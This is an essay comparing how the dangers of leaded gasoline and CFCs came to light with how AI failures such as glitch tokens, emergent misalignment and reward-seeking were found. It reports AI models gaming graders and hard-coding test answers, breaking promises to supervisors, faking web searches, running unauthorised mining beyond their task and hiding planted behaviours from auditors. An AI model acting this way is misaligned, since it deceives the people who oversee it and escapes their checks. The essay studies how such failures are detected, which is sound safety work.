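The chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule. It can destroy roughly 100,000 of them before it ends up in a more stable compound and returns to the lower atmosphere. This is how chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer at concentrations of parts per trillion, even though ozone there is measured in parts per million.

Molina and Rowland published the argument in Nature in June 1974. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan had already worked out the chlorine cycle while assessing exhaust from the planned space shuttle, a small source of chlorine. Lovelock had measured a large source, CFCs, but had not considered their chemistry. Rowland and Molina connected the two findings by asking where CFCs would go, and they discovered the hazard without having asked whether CFCs were dangerous.

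The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had clearly observed the predicted loss of ozone. The case for the ban rested on laboratory chemistry, calculations and measurements of CFCs.

### The hole over Antarctica

British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica in 1957, long before anyone suspected that CFCs could destroy it. They used a ground-based instrument that compares wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight that ozone absorbs to different degrees. A reading of 300 Dobson units means that all the ozone overhead would form a layer 3 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C.

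In the early 1980s Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey was preparing an open-day display to reassure visitors that ozone levels were the same as 20 years earlier, but he found that the spring values were lower. In May 1985 he, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner reported in Nature that the October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to below 200, and suggested that CFCs were responsible.

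NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. Its software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect, since nobody had seen such low values before, but it kept them, contrary to a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw them away. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed that many of the marked readings came from Antarctica in October 1983. They checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300. The station's figures were wrong, but the disagreement cast doubt on the satellite data. By the time the British paper appeared, the NASA team had worked out what was happening and had submitted a summary for a conference in August 1985.

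The satellite had recorded the ozone hole, and the people in charge of its data had noticed the low readings, but they lost time deciding whether the readings were an error. They looked like an instrument fault, and the only independent check available seemed to confirm this.

Nobody had predicted the hole, either. Models based on the 1974 chemistry had forecast a gradual loss of ozone, mostly at high altitudes. The Antarctic loss was sudden and much lower down, where there are too few single oxygen atoms in early spring for the original cycle to work quickly. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which form in the cold of the polar winter, turn chlorine from stable compounds into forms that sunlight can easily break apart. Other researchers showed that two molecules of chlorine monoxide can then combine and release their chlorine again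 in sunlight, without single oxygen atoms. In 1987 instruments on aircraft flown into the hole measured high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low.

That September, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the production of CFCs, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

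## What the AI cases share with the environmental ones, and where they differ

People came across the AI and environmental problems in similar ways, but the two groups of cases differ in scale. Governments agreed to cut CFC production 59 years after Midgley and Henne first made CFC-12. OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT within nine days of Rumbelow and Watkins publishing their glitch tokens, judging by the date in *Glitch Tokens*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject.

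In the table, discovery of the lead problem means Patterson's 1965 estimate of how much extra lead ordinary people carried, because doctors already knew about poisoned workers. Discovery of the CFC problem means Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper.

| Case | What existing tests measured | Where the problem lay | What exposed it, and its purpose | First wrong explanation | Introduction to discovery | Discovery to remedy |
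| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaded gasoline | Whether service-station workers were ill | Lead from exhaust building up in air, sea and people | Measurements of tiny amounts of lead, for dating rocks | A local fault in the laboratory | 42 years | 11 years to the first required cuts, 30 to the end of US sales |
| CFCs | Whether the gas poisoned animals | The stratosphere | A gas detector, for tracing summer haze | "No conceivable hazard" | 46 years | 4 years to the US spray-can ban, 13 to the Montreal Protocol |
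| Adversarial examples | Accuracy on held-out pictures | Tiny changes chosen to suit a network's weights | Step-by-step changes to a picture, for learning how a network recognises objects | Extreme nonlinearity or overfitting | Unknown; older classifiers probably had the same weakness | No full remedy by 2018, seven years later |
| Grokking | Accuracy at the usual stopping point | Training long after memorisation | Tests on held-out sums, for learning how many examples a network needs | None on record | Not applicable | None needed |
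| Glitch tokens | Answers to ordinary questions | Tokens the model had hardly met in training | Clustering of embeddings, for a prompt generator | Embeddings nearest the origin | About 4 years from GPT-2 (2019) | Within 9 days of publication in ChatGPT; newer models have new ones |
| Emergent misalignment | Whether the model wrote insecure code and could tell | Answers on other subjects | An off-topic question to a model built for studying self-knowledge | None on record | Soon after fine-tuning | Retraining worked within months, but some repairs hide the problem |
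| ROME | Whether the agent completed its task | Network traffic outside the task | A firewall, for catching unauthorised traffic | A configuration error or an intruder | During training | Not given |
| Goblins | Whether answers were correct and useful | Choice of words | Word counts, after complaints about overfamiliarity | None on record | The month GPT-5.1 came out | 4 months to withdraw the Nerdy personality; GPT-5.5 still affected |

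### Products that passed their tests

CFCs are the clearest example of a product that passed its tests and did harm somewhere else. The Bureau of Mines tested whether the gas would hurt an animal that breathed it, and correctly found that it would not. Leaded gasoline is a less clear example, because it had already killed workers when a committee cleared it in 1926, and the committee asked for more research.

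Among the AI cases, glitch tokens and the goblins fit this description best. OpenAI had released the models, and its usual tests missed both problems. Szegedy's image classifier also did well on ordinary pictures. ROME was still in training when the firewall triggered an alert, so it had not yet passed any tests, although its scores had the same kind of gap.

Emergent misalignment fits only if the product is OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose automatic checker accepted Betley's training file. But Betley had to edit the file to get it accepted, so this was hardly a normal test. Grokking doesn't fit at all, because the network failed its test on held-out sums at first and unexpectedly passed later.

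The harm from leaded gasoline was hard to see at first because exhaust took decades to build up. In most of the AI cases, the failure was already there, but nobody had tried the right input or asked the right question. GPT-3, for example, was unable to handle the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" as soon as it was trained. Grokking is the exception, because it appeared only after the network was trained for longer.

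### Measurements made for another purpose

Patterson's measurements and the firewall in the ROME case both revealed problems they weren't meant to find. Jensen's search for DDT likewise turned up PCBs. Szegedy's altered pictures also revealed a problem, though he had made them to understand a network that worked well.

In two other cases, the researchers were measuring roughly the right thing, and a different part of the work was accidental. OpenAI's held-out tests were meant to detect whether a network had learned a general rule, and they did, but nobody had planned the length of the run. Betley's question about human values was already about alignment, but he asked it of a model he had built for another study. The goblin case hardly fits, because somebody had added the word to the list before OpenAI counted it.

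The CFC case fits the pattern only in part, because Lovelock measured where the gas was and other scientists worked out what it would do. The discovery of glitch tokens also took two steps. Rumbelow and Watkins found some odd strings through clustering, but they saw the failure only when they asked ChatGPT about them.

Another user of these models, like Lovelock, noticed an anomaly and found a use for it without treating it as a sign of danger. Three days before Rumbelow and Watkins published, posts in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) recommended asking GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a "fun exercise" and explained that reactions to such tokens could help identify related models. ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute", for instance, while an older model answered "disperse". Lovelock had similarly recommended CFCs as tracers for air and seawater.

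### From nuisance to finding

Patterson spent years trying to remove lead from his laboratory. The ROME team treated its first alerts as an ordinary security incident, and OpenAI saw little cause for alarm when it first counted mentions of goblins. In all three cases, the anomaly had to persist or return before anyone investigated it as a problem in its own right. Betley's team took a single low self-rating seriously because the project was about whether such ratings could be trusted. Szegedy also recognised that he had found something, but he set the finding aside.

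In every case, someone eventually treated the anomaly as a finding. This is a weak similarity, because anomalies that everyone dismissed never become known cases. The known cases do show that recognition can take a long time even when the person who sees the anomaly is highly skilled.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe organisations that try to shorten this delay. Some operators of nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers have good safety records partly because they encourage staff to report every anomaly and near miss. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people get so many warnings that they stop reacting to them. A company that investigated every odd answer from a chatbot would soon have this problem.

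Of the AI cases, glitch tokens best combine all three similarities to the environmental ones, and adversarial examples come close. The others share only some of them, so the history of lead or CFCs is a limited guide to AI failures in general.

### Midgley's products in arguments about AI

Several writers have compared AI with leaded gasoline or CFCs, mostly to explain how a useful invention can do harm. Steven Johnson's *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* describes how Thomas Midgley, who developed both products, solved two urgent problems and caused damage on a global scale. A 2023 Valley News column, *Be careful what you wish for*, applies Johnson's warning about well-meaning innovators to people exploring the limits of AI. Good intentions are a weak basis for the comparison, though, because inventors of harmless products have them too.

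Hendrycks and colleagues list lead, CFCs, asbestos, tobacco and thalidomide as products whose dangers took years to discover, and argue that AI systems may also have flaws that stay hidden for years. Their example is KataGo, a very strong program for the board game Go, which amateurs could consistently beat once researchers had found a weakness. This shows that a program can perform very well and still have a serious flaw. However, the researchers found the flaw by attacking the program, whereas Patterson discovered lead contamination while trying to measure the age of the Earth.

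The same paper recommends introducing AI slowly, so that flaws can appear before they affect many people. The history of lead shows that waiting is not enough. The additive had been on sale for four decades when Patterson published his estimates, and Kehoe had spent most of that time measuring lead with contaminated equipment. The advice in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from a study of past hazards, fits this history better because it includes long-term monitoring and work to reduce "blind spots".

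*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses CFCs as an example of an accident, meaning harm that people cause without realising it. It also mentions an accident at OpenAI, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe in more detail. Researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when a code change reversed the sign of its reward. The model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text while the researchers slept, and they discovered the mistake when training finished. This accident was much more likely to be discovered than the harm from CFCs, because the researchers were bound to look at the model's text, while nobody had a reason to follow refrigerant gases into the stratosphere.

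Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues that the worst AI failures will probably be ones this process misses, sometimes because nobody knows what to look for. His historical example is leaded gasoline, whose harm would have shown up only in a large test lasting decades.

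He considers the objection that anything capable of wiping out humanity would be more obvious, since "dead bodies draw attention." He replies that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and that a stronger effect of this kind could build up unnoticed and make a later disaster possible. The deaths at the lead plants offer him some support, because they drew attention mainly to the dangers of making and handling the additive, and sales soon resumed.

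*Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, credits Wentworth with the comparison but draws a different lesson, which is to listen to critics before an AI system becomes widespread. According to the essay, General Motors had both a warning about leaded gasoline and an alternative to it. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, argued that leaded gasoline endangered public health. Midgley had shown that ethanol could also stop engines from knocking, but General Motors could not patent ethanol.

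Wentworth makes the danger of lead sound more hidden than it was. Lead was a known poison, and Henderson had predicted slow, widespread poisoning before the government's committee reported. But the critics had no reliable measurement of how much lead ordinary people were absorbing, so Kehoe could answer them with his own figures. Listening to the critics would have helped, and so would funding the research the committee requested.

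CFCs are a better example for Wentworth because the danger to the ozone layer was much harder to foresee. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning to 1974, though it adds that some people may think scientists missed earlier clues. By contrast, the agency's second volume of *Late lessons* lists lead in gasoline among "long-known" issues.

AI failures also differ in how much warning there was. Reward hacking was already familiar when METR's models cheated, so it resembles lead. Emergent misalignment is closer to CFCs, since the safety researchers Evans's team surveyed found the results highly surprising. There were some earlier clues, however. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) places the discovery among other studies of unexpected behaviour and the limits of alignment, and Vaugrante and colleagues had already seen a similar effect.

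In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans uses Midgley to argue for caution, but he prefers small experiments to a pause in AI development. Gans points out that a pause would delay benefits such as advances in cancer detection. Small experiments could reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. This advice suits AI better than it suits leaded gasoline. The 1925 examinations of service-station workers were a small experiment that missed the main danger, but Betley's team needed only 6,000 training examples and a few questions to find emergent misalignment.

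### Repeating the experiment

Researchers can usually repeat an AI experiment quickly. Power and colleagues recommend their arithmetic tasks partly because one graphics processor is enough to reproduce the experiments. Betley's team could change the training data and see what difference it made. Patterson could not remove the effects of leaded gasoline from the environment, so he had to estimate natural lead levels indirectly, which gave Kehoe more room to dispute the conclusion.

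As a result, researchers learned more in a year about the causes of emergent misalignment than Patterson could about the health effects of lead. ROME is an exception, because the reason for the mining is unclear from the team's account.

Evidence of AI failures can disappear. Rumbelow and Watkins could not go back to an earlier version of ChatGPT once it had changed. The LessWrong index lists a January 2024 post about "the final days of open GPT-3 research". Patterson could still dig up snow that had fallen before the Industrial Revolution, but an outsider cannot test a private model after its developer has withdrawn it.

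### Patches and their limits

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. No one could do anything comparable about lead that cars had already burned. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades after they escape, so a ban takes longer to work than a software update. This is probably the most important difference between the two groups, because an early mistake with AI doesn't have to keep doing harm for generations.

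Some AI failures are harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies and train them further. Sara Hooker, who leads a research laboratory at Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no constraint" to stop people who can do this from undoing much of a model's alignment. Failures can also pass from one model to the next, as OpenAI discovered with the goblins.

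A patch may also hide a problem without fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors, but they also have a reason to make the program fail silently. He thinks training a model on human ratings has the same weakness, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters.

The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found shows this worry is realistic, although they used different kinds of training. But one of the repairs they tested worked well, so Wentworth's argument is a reason to check repairs with new questions rather than to assume every repair fails.

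A drop in an AI model's measured failures may mean only that the failures have become harder to detect, whereas a drop in the lead measured in children's blood meant that there was less lead in it.

Wentworth's essay also prompted a debate about whether gradual improvement could work for much more powerful AI. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers starting with a model that is more or less under control and improving it until it fully accepts human correction. It still calls trying to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and likely to fail. The failures discovered so far can't settle the debate, because people were able to investigate and try again after each one.

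### Who was exposed

By the time Patterson published his estimates, almost everyone in the United States was breathing lead from gasoline. Truthful AI made its misaligned models for research, and the misbehaviour was discovered before anyone offered the models to the public. The ROME team discovered its agent's mining during training, and grokking harmed nobody. Glitch tokens and goblins did reach the public, but they mostly caused confusion or amusement.

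In these AI cases, the more worrying failures appeared in research or training, while those in widely used products were mild. This is almost the reverse of what happened with lead and CFCs. Describing emergent misalignment as a harm on the scale of leaded gasoline would be misleading.

The research models still matter because other people could make the same mistake with a fine-tuning service. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that he was worried because the effect seemed "so easy to activate". For now, this is only a warning about what might happen to users.

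In most of the European Environment Agency's cases, people had an early warning and did not act on it. Its second volume also examines false alarms, in which governments regulated something that later turned out not to need it. Either mistake is possible with emergent misalignment, because nobody yet knows how serious it will be in ordinary use. The agency also points out that the costs of prevention tend to be immediate and easy to count, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. That difference made it easier to delay action on lead, and it could do the same for AI repairs that are more expensive than withdrawing a chatbot's personality.

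### Outsiders and insiders

Patterson, Lovelock, Rowland and Molina worked outside the industries whose products they studied, although oil companies paid for some of Patterson's early research. Several of the people who discovered the AI failures, however, worked for the developer. OpenAI employees found grokking and the goblins, Szegedy worked at Google, and the ROME team investigated its own agent. Betley, Rumbelow and Watkins did not work at OpenAI, but all three were working on AI safety, so they had more reason than most people to notice a misbehaving model.

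Insiders have evidence that outsiders lack, such as the training records that the ROME team and OpenAI used to trace their problems. But insiders can also use their evidence to defend a product. Kehoe had better access to the lead industry's workers than any outside critic, and he used his results to defend the industry's product for decades. OpenAI and the ROME team deserve credit for publishing embarrassing findings about their own models, but the public can't tell how many similar findings companies have kept to themselves.

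Outsiders studying AI also depend on developers for access to the models. Rumbelow and Watkins could prompt GPT-3 but could not inspect its embeddings, and Betley's team needed OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o. Patterson could collect seawater and snow without permission from the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive for gasoline.

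## Whether deliberate testing would have found these failures

Once someone had thought of each failure, checking for it was easy. Rumbelow and Watkins needed one pass through a model's vocabulary, Betley's team needed eight open questions, and anyone with a graphics processor could have let a small network train for longer. Some argue that tests cover only the failures their writers have imagined, so safety work also needs open-ended research. Sceptics reply that accidental discoveries make good stories, and that nobody counts the oddities that led nowhere or the failures that planned tests caught. Others think that habits of observation, which a laboratory can deliberately adopt, mattered more than luck.

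### How early someone could have found them

Anyone could have found glitch tokens in GPT-2 about four years before Rumbelow and Watkins did, and adversarial examples could probably have been found even longer before their discovery.

It is harder to judge whether deliberate testing would have found grokking. The transformer design dates from 2017, more than four years before the OpenAI paper, but the test seems worth the compute only in hindsight. The full run on modular division took about a thousand times as much compute as stopping after memorisation, and longer training doesn't help on every task. Someone planning the experiment would have had no reason to choose a million steps over ten thousand.

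Emergent misalignment had much less time to go unnoticed, at least in GPT-4o, which came out nine months before the team announced its results. If a tester had asked the insecure-code model each of the eight questions once, and 20% of answers are misaligned on average, the tester would have had at least an 83% chance of seeing a misaligned answer (1 − 0.8⁸). The chance is higher if some questions produce misaligned answers more often than others. On the larger set of questions, where the rate was 5.9%, fifty answers would have given a chance of about 95%.

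Deliberate testing could have found ROME's mining only a little earlier, because the team noticed it during training. It might have caught the OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins sooner. OpenAI thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and comparing word counts between versions could have revealed it even if no one had thought to look for goblins.

### Searching without a named target

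The case for open-ended research starts with the argument that human-written tests can only check for risks that people "have already conceptualized and learned to measure", as Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken put it in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* makes the same point. Emergent misalignment is the best example. Safety researchers found the results highly surprising even when they saw them on a list, so experts writing tests in 2024 would probably have left it out.

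This is a good argument against relying on fixed tests, but it doesn't prove that safety depends on research into unrelated questions. Both teams propose planned searches that don't target a particular failure. DeepMind's agent talks to two models using prompts it writes itself, and reports any consistent difference between the models. It found that one Gemini model kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne", and that another put emojis into scripts meant to be read aloud. Such an agent would probably have found the goblins too.

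OpenAI has tried searching for failures using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated reviewer then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. In retrospect, this would have exposed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before its release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

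The search found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period. It was less reliable at predicting how often a failure would happen. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

These searches probably wouldn't have found glitch tokens, because hardly anyone types " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a chatbot. They also couldn't have found grokking, which happens during training and not in a finished model. And they depend on AI that is capable enough to do the searching. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out what ChatGPT had done wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.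 But o1, which was only about a year old, was not capable enough to do this work well.

Accidental discoveries were therefore harder to replace with deliberate testing in 2019 or 2023 than they are now. Yaqub is similarly cautious about serendipity in science generally, arguing that it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

### Reward-seeking, a failure found on purpose

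Some failures are easier to find by testing for them deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's work. A model that optimises for a high score and one that optimises for what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so observation alone would not distinguish them.

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research published a test that separates them (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos and articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then received a programming task they could complete only by breaking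 a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An earlier form of the test had failed because its documents described the wishes of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. Setting the grader against another party solved this. The researchers also trained models to please a particular party and confirmed that the new test could identify that party.

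These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't measure how often the released model would break a promise. The documents also seem to have made the early version more honest whichever story it learned, perhaps just by mentioning honesty so often. That is a reason to rely on the difference between the two copies rather than either percentage alone.

It is hard to imagine anyone running this comparison by accident, but chance observations can suggest what a directed test should look for. Other researchers had described reward-seeking by 2023, and in their own earlier work Højmark and colleagues had seen models reason openly about how to pass tests, so they didn't start from theory alone.

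### How well auditors find planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well people or programs find an unknown failure by planting one and keeping it secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this in *AuditBench* (2026) with 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each with two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right.

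With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. For the type of model that was hardest to audit, the average across all the tools was 22.2%. The right tool could make a large difference in a particular case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with the best tools.

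The investigator often had the evidence and still guessed wrong. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that examined the model's activations picked out features related to the inputs and outputs of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. This result supports open-ended research better than any anecdote about a discovery, because the researchers knew how many behaviours there were to find.

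The percentages may not apply to failures that arise naturally. Planted behaviours could be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what happens inside a model. They could also be harder to find, because these models had learned not to confess, whereas Betley's model rated itself poorly as soon as he asked. In at least one similar exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

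Another difficulty is that a model can have faults that nobody planted. DeepMind's agent examined a model that other researchers had trained to assume every user was a woman. The agent reported several real differences from the original model, such as shorter answers with less formatting, but never the planted assumption.

Auditing methods are still improving. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that restricted fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. That could help with models like the one Betley's team trained to misbehave only after a trigger. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods.

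### The missing count

According to Yaqub, Merton acknowledged that many of the anecdotes he collected were exaggerated or apocryphal. The researcher Bhaven Sampat goes further, saying that "serendipity is a hypothesis, not a fact", as quoted in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. He tested the hypothesis by looking at how often medical research funded for one disease proved useful for another.

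Selective retelling can make accidental discoveries look much more important than they are. Suppose researchers find 900 failures through planned tests and 10 by accident. If people retell half of the accidental discoveries but only one in 300 of those from planned tests, the public will hear about five accidental discoveries and three from tests.

*Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel prizes, and about one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity. This figure is more useful than a list of favourite anecdotes, but it leaves out every surprise that led to no discovery.

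Kevin Dunbar avoided that problem by studying laboratories while they worked. Over six years, he analysed scientists' conversations at leading North American universities. Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments they discussed gave unexpected results. Major discoveries are far rarer, so most surprises must lead to something minor or to nothing. Dunbar found "some truth" in the idea of accidental discovery, but also "a large myth surrounding it".

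No one has counted how many AI failures were found by accident. Grokking, glitch tokens and emergent misalignment are famous partly because they were found that way, so they can't be used to estimate what share of failures are. But even a biased sample can prove that testing has gaps, and glitch tokens went unnoticed for years.

### Two hundred unrelated projects

Even if each project is very unlikely to expose a particular failure, a large research field might do so fairly reliably. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every unrelated project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. Each project then has a 99.5% chance of missing it, and the chance that at least one of 200 independent projects exposes it is

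1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63

or about 63%. The result depends heavily on the word "independent", as well as on what researchers do with an anomaly once they see it.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 independent projects | 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ | 63% |
| 20 groups of ten projects, where all ten see the same things | 1 − 0.995²⁰ | 10% |
| Half of all failures have a 1% chance per project, and the other half have none | 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) | 43% |
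| Independent projects that follow up only one exposure in five | 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ | 18% |

AI researchers often use the same few models and standard tests. If every team stops training soon after its network has memorised the examples, 200 teams will miss grokking just as one would. Yaqub also warns that close networks of researchers can discourage serendipity through groupthink. In the third row of the table, extra projects can never raise the chance above 50%, because half of the failures are in areas where nobody is working.

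Random sampling comes closer to real independence. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A failure that happens in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. But a larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of conversation. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it would never have included ROME's mining, and the paper's predictions were about 37 times less accurate for failures connected with agents.

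Deliberate testing can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

### Luck and habits

Thompson and Copeland (2023) summarise the case for habits in the subtitle of *Serendipity in research and development*, which recommends "patterns for paying attention". *Predictable serendipity* also supports this case, noting that many discoveries attributed to luck came soon after the first use of a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. Two of the AI cases fit this well. Biggio's team found a form of adversarial attack independently of Szegedy, and Vaugrante and colleagues saw signs of emergent misalignment before Betley did. But the tools were not always new. Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means,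 which is decades old, and the OpenAI team needed only a record of accuracy.

The biologist Salvador Luria recommended "controlled sloppiness", which means letting conditions vary but keeping track of how. According to Yaqub, many scientists had measured how well microbes survive ultraviolet light while carefully keeping the lighting the same. Kelner and Dulbecco sometimes put their plates near a window, and discovered that daylight changed the result. The forgotten run at OpenAI was similarly sloppy, and the automatic tests recorded it.

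A laboratory could deliberately leave one run in fifty going for much longer, rather than relying on someone to forget an experiment. A company could also put Betley's question about human values to every model it fine-tunes. These routines could have found what researchers discovered by luck, though the long runs would be expensive.

This is the most useful of the three arguments, but selection bias affects it as well. The habits of people who made discoveries are well known, while equally careful people who found nothing have left no record. Nobody seems to have compared AI laboratories with and without these habits.

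### Practices worth adopting

The cases best support recording more than an experiment needs, since such records revealed grokking and let the ROME team trace the mining. Storage is cheap, but researchers have limited time to check what they record. If a team watches 100 unrelated measurements and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, about 63% of runs will set off at least one. Anthropic's comparison tool has a similar problem, since it can flag thousands of features when only a few matter. It makes sense to record widely but consult most of the records only after something else has gone wrong, as the ROME team did.

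Asking every fine-tuned model open questions takes even less effort. It would very probably have caught emergent misalignment in its original form, but it can miss models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. Models may also recognise standard questions as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests and mistook 5.38% of the real conversations for tests. Developers should also test models on some real conversations, including ones that resemble the fine-tuning data.

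Tracing oddities to a cause takes much more work than finding them. If OpenAI had traced the goblin mentions to their cause when it first counted them, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5. But DeepMind's agent produced nearly 50 findings for each pair of models, including a preference for one method of calculating Fibonacci numbers, and no company could trace them all. A habit that becomes more common from one model to the next, as the goblin mentions did, is a good candidate for investigation.

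Early publication lets other people check their own models. Most researchers could not do this while Szegedy delayed publishing, whereas Rumbelow and Watkins posted their glitch tokens within weeks. But attackers can read the same posts, so a developer may need time to repair a dangerous failure before anyone publishes it.

Researchers could also publish the anomalies that led nowhere. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* (2026) notes that scientific papers typically leave out dead ends and aimless exploration. A public list of anomalies, including those that turned out to be ordinary bugs, would help show how often an anomaly is worth pursuing.
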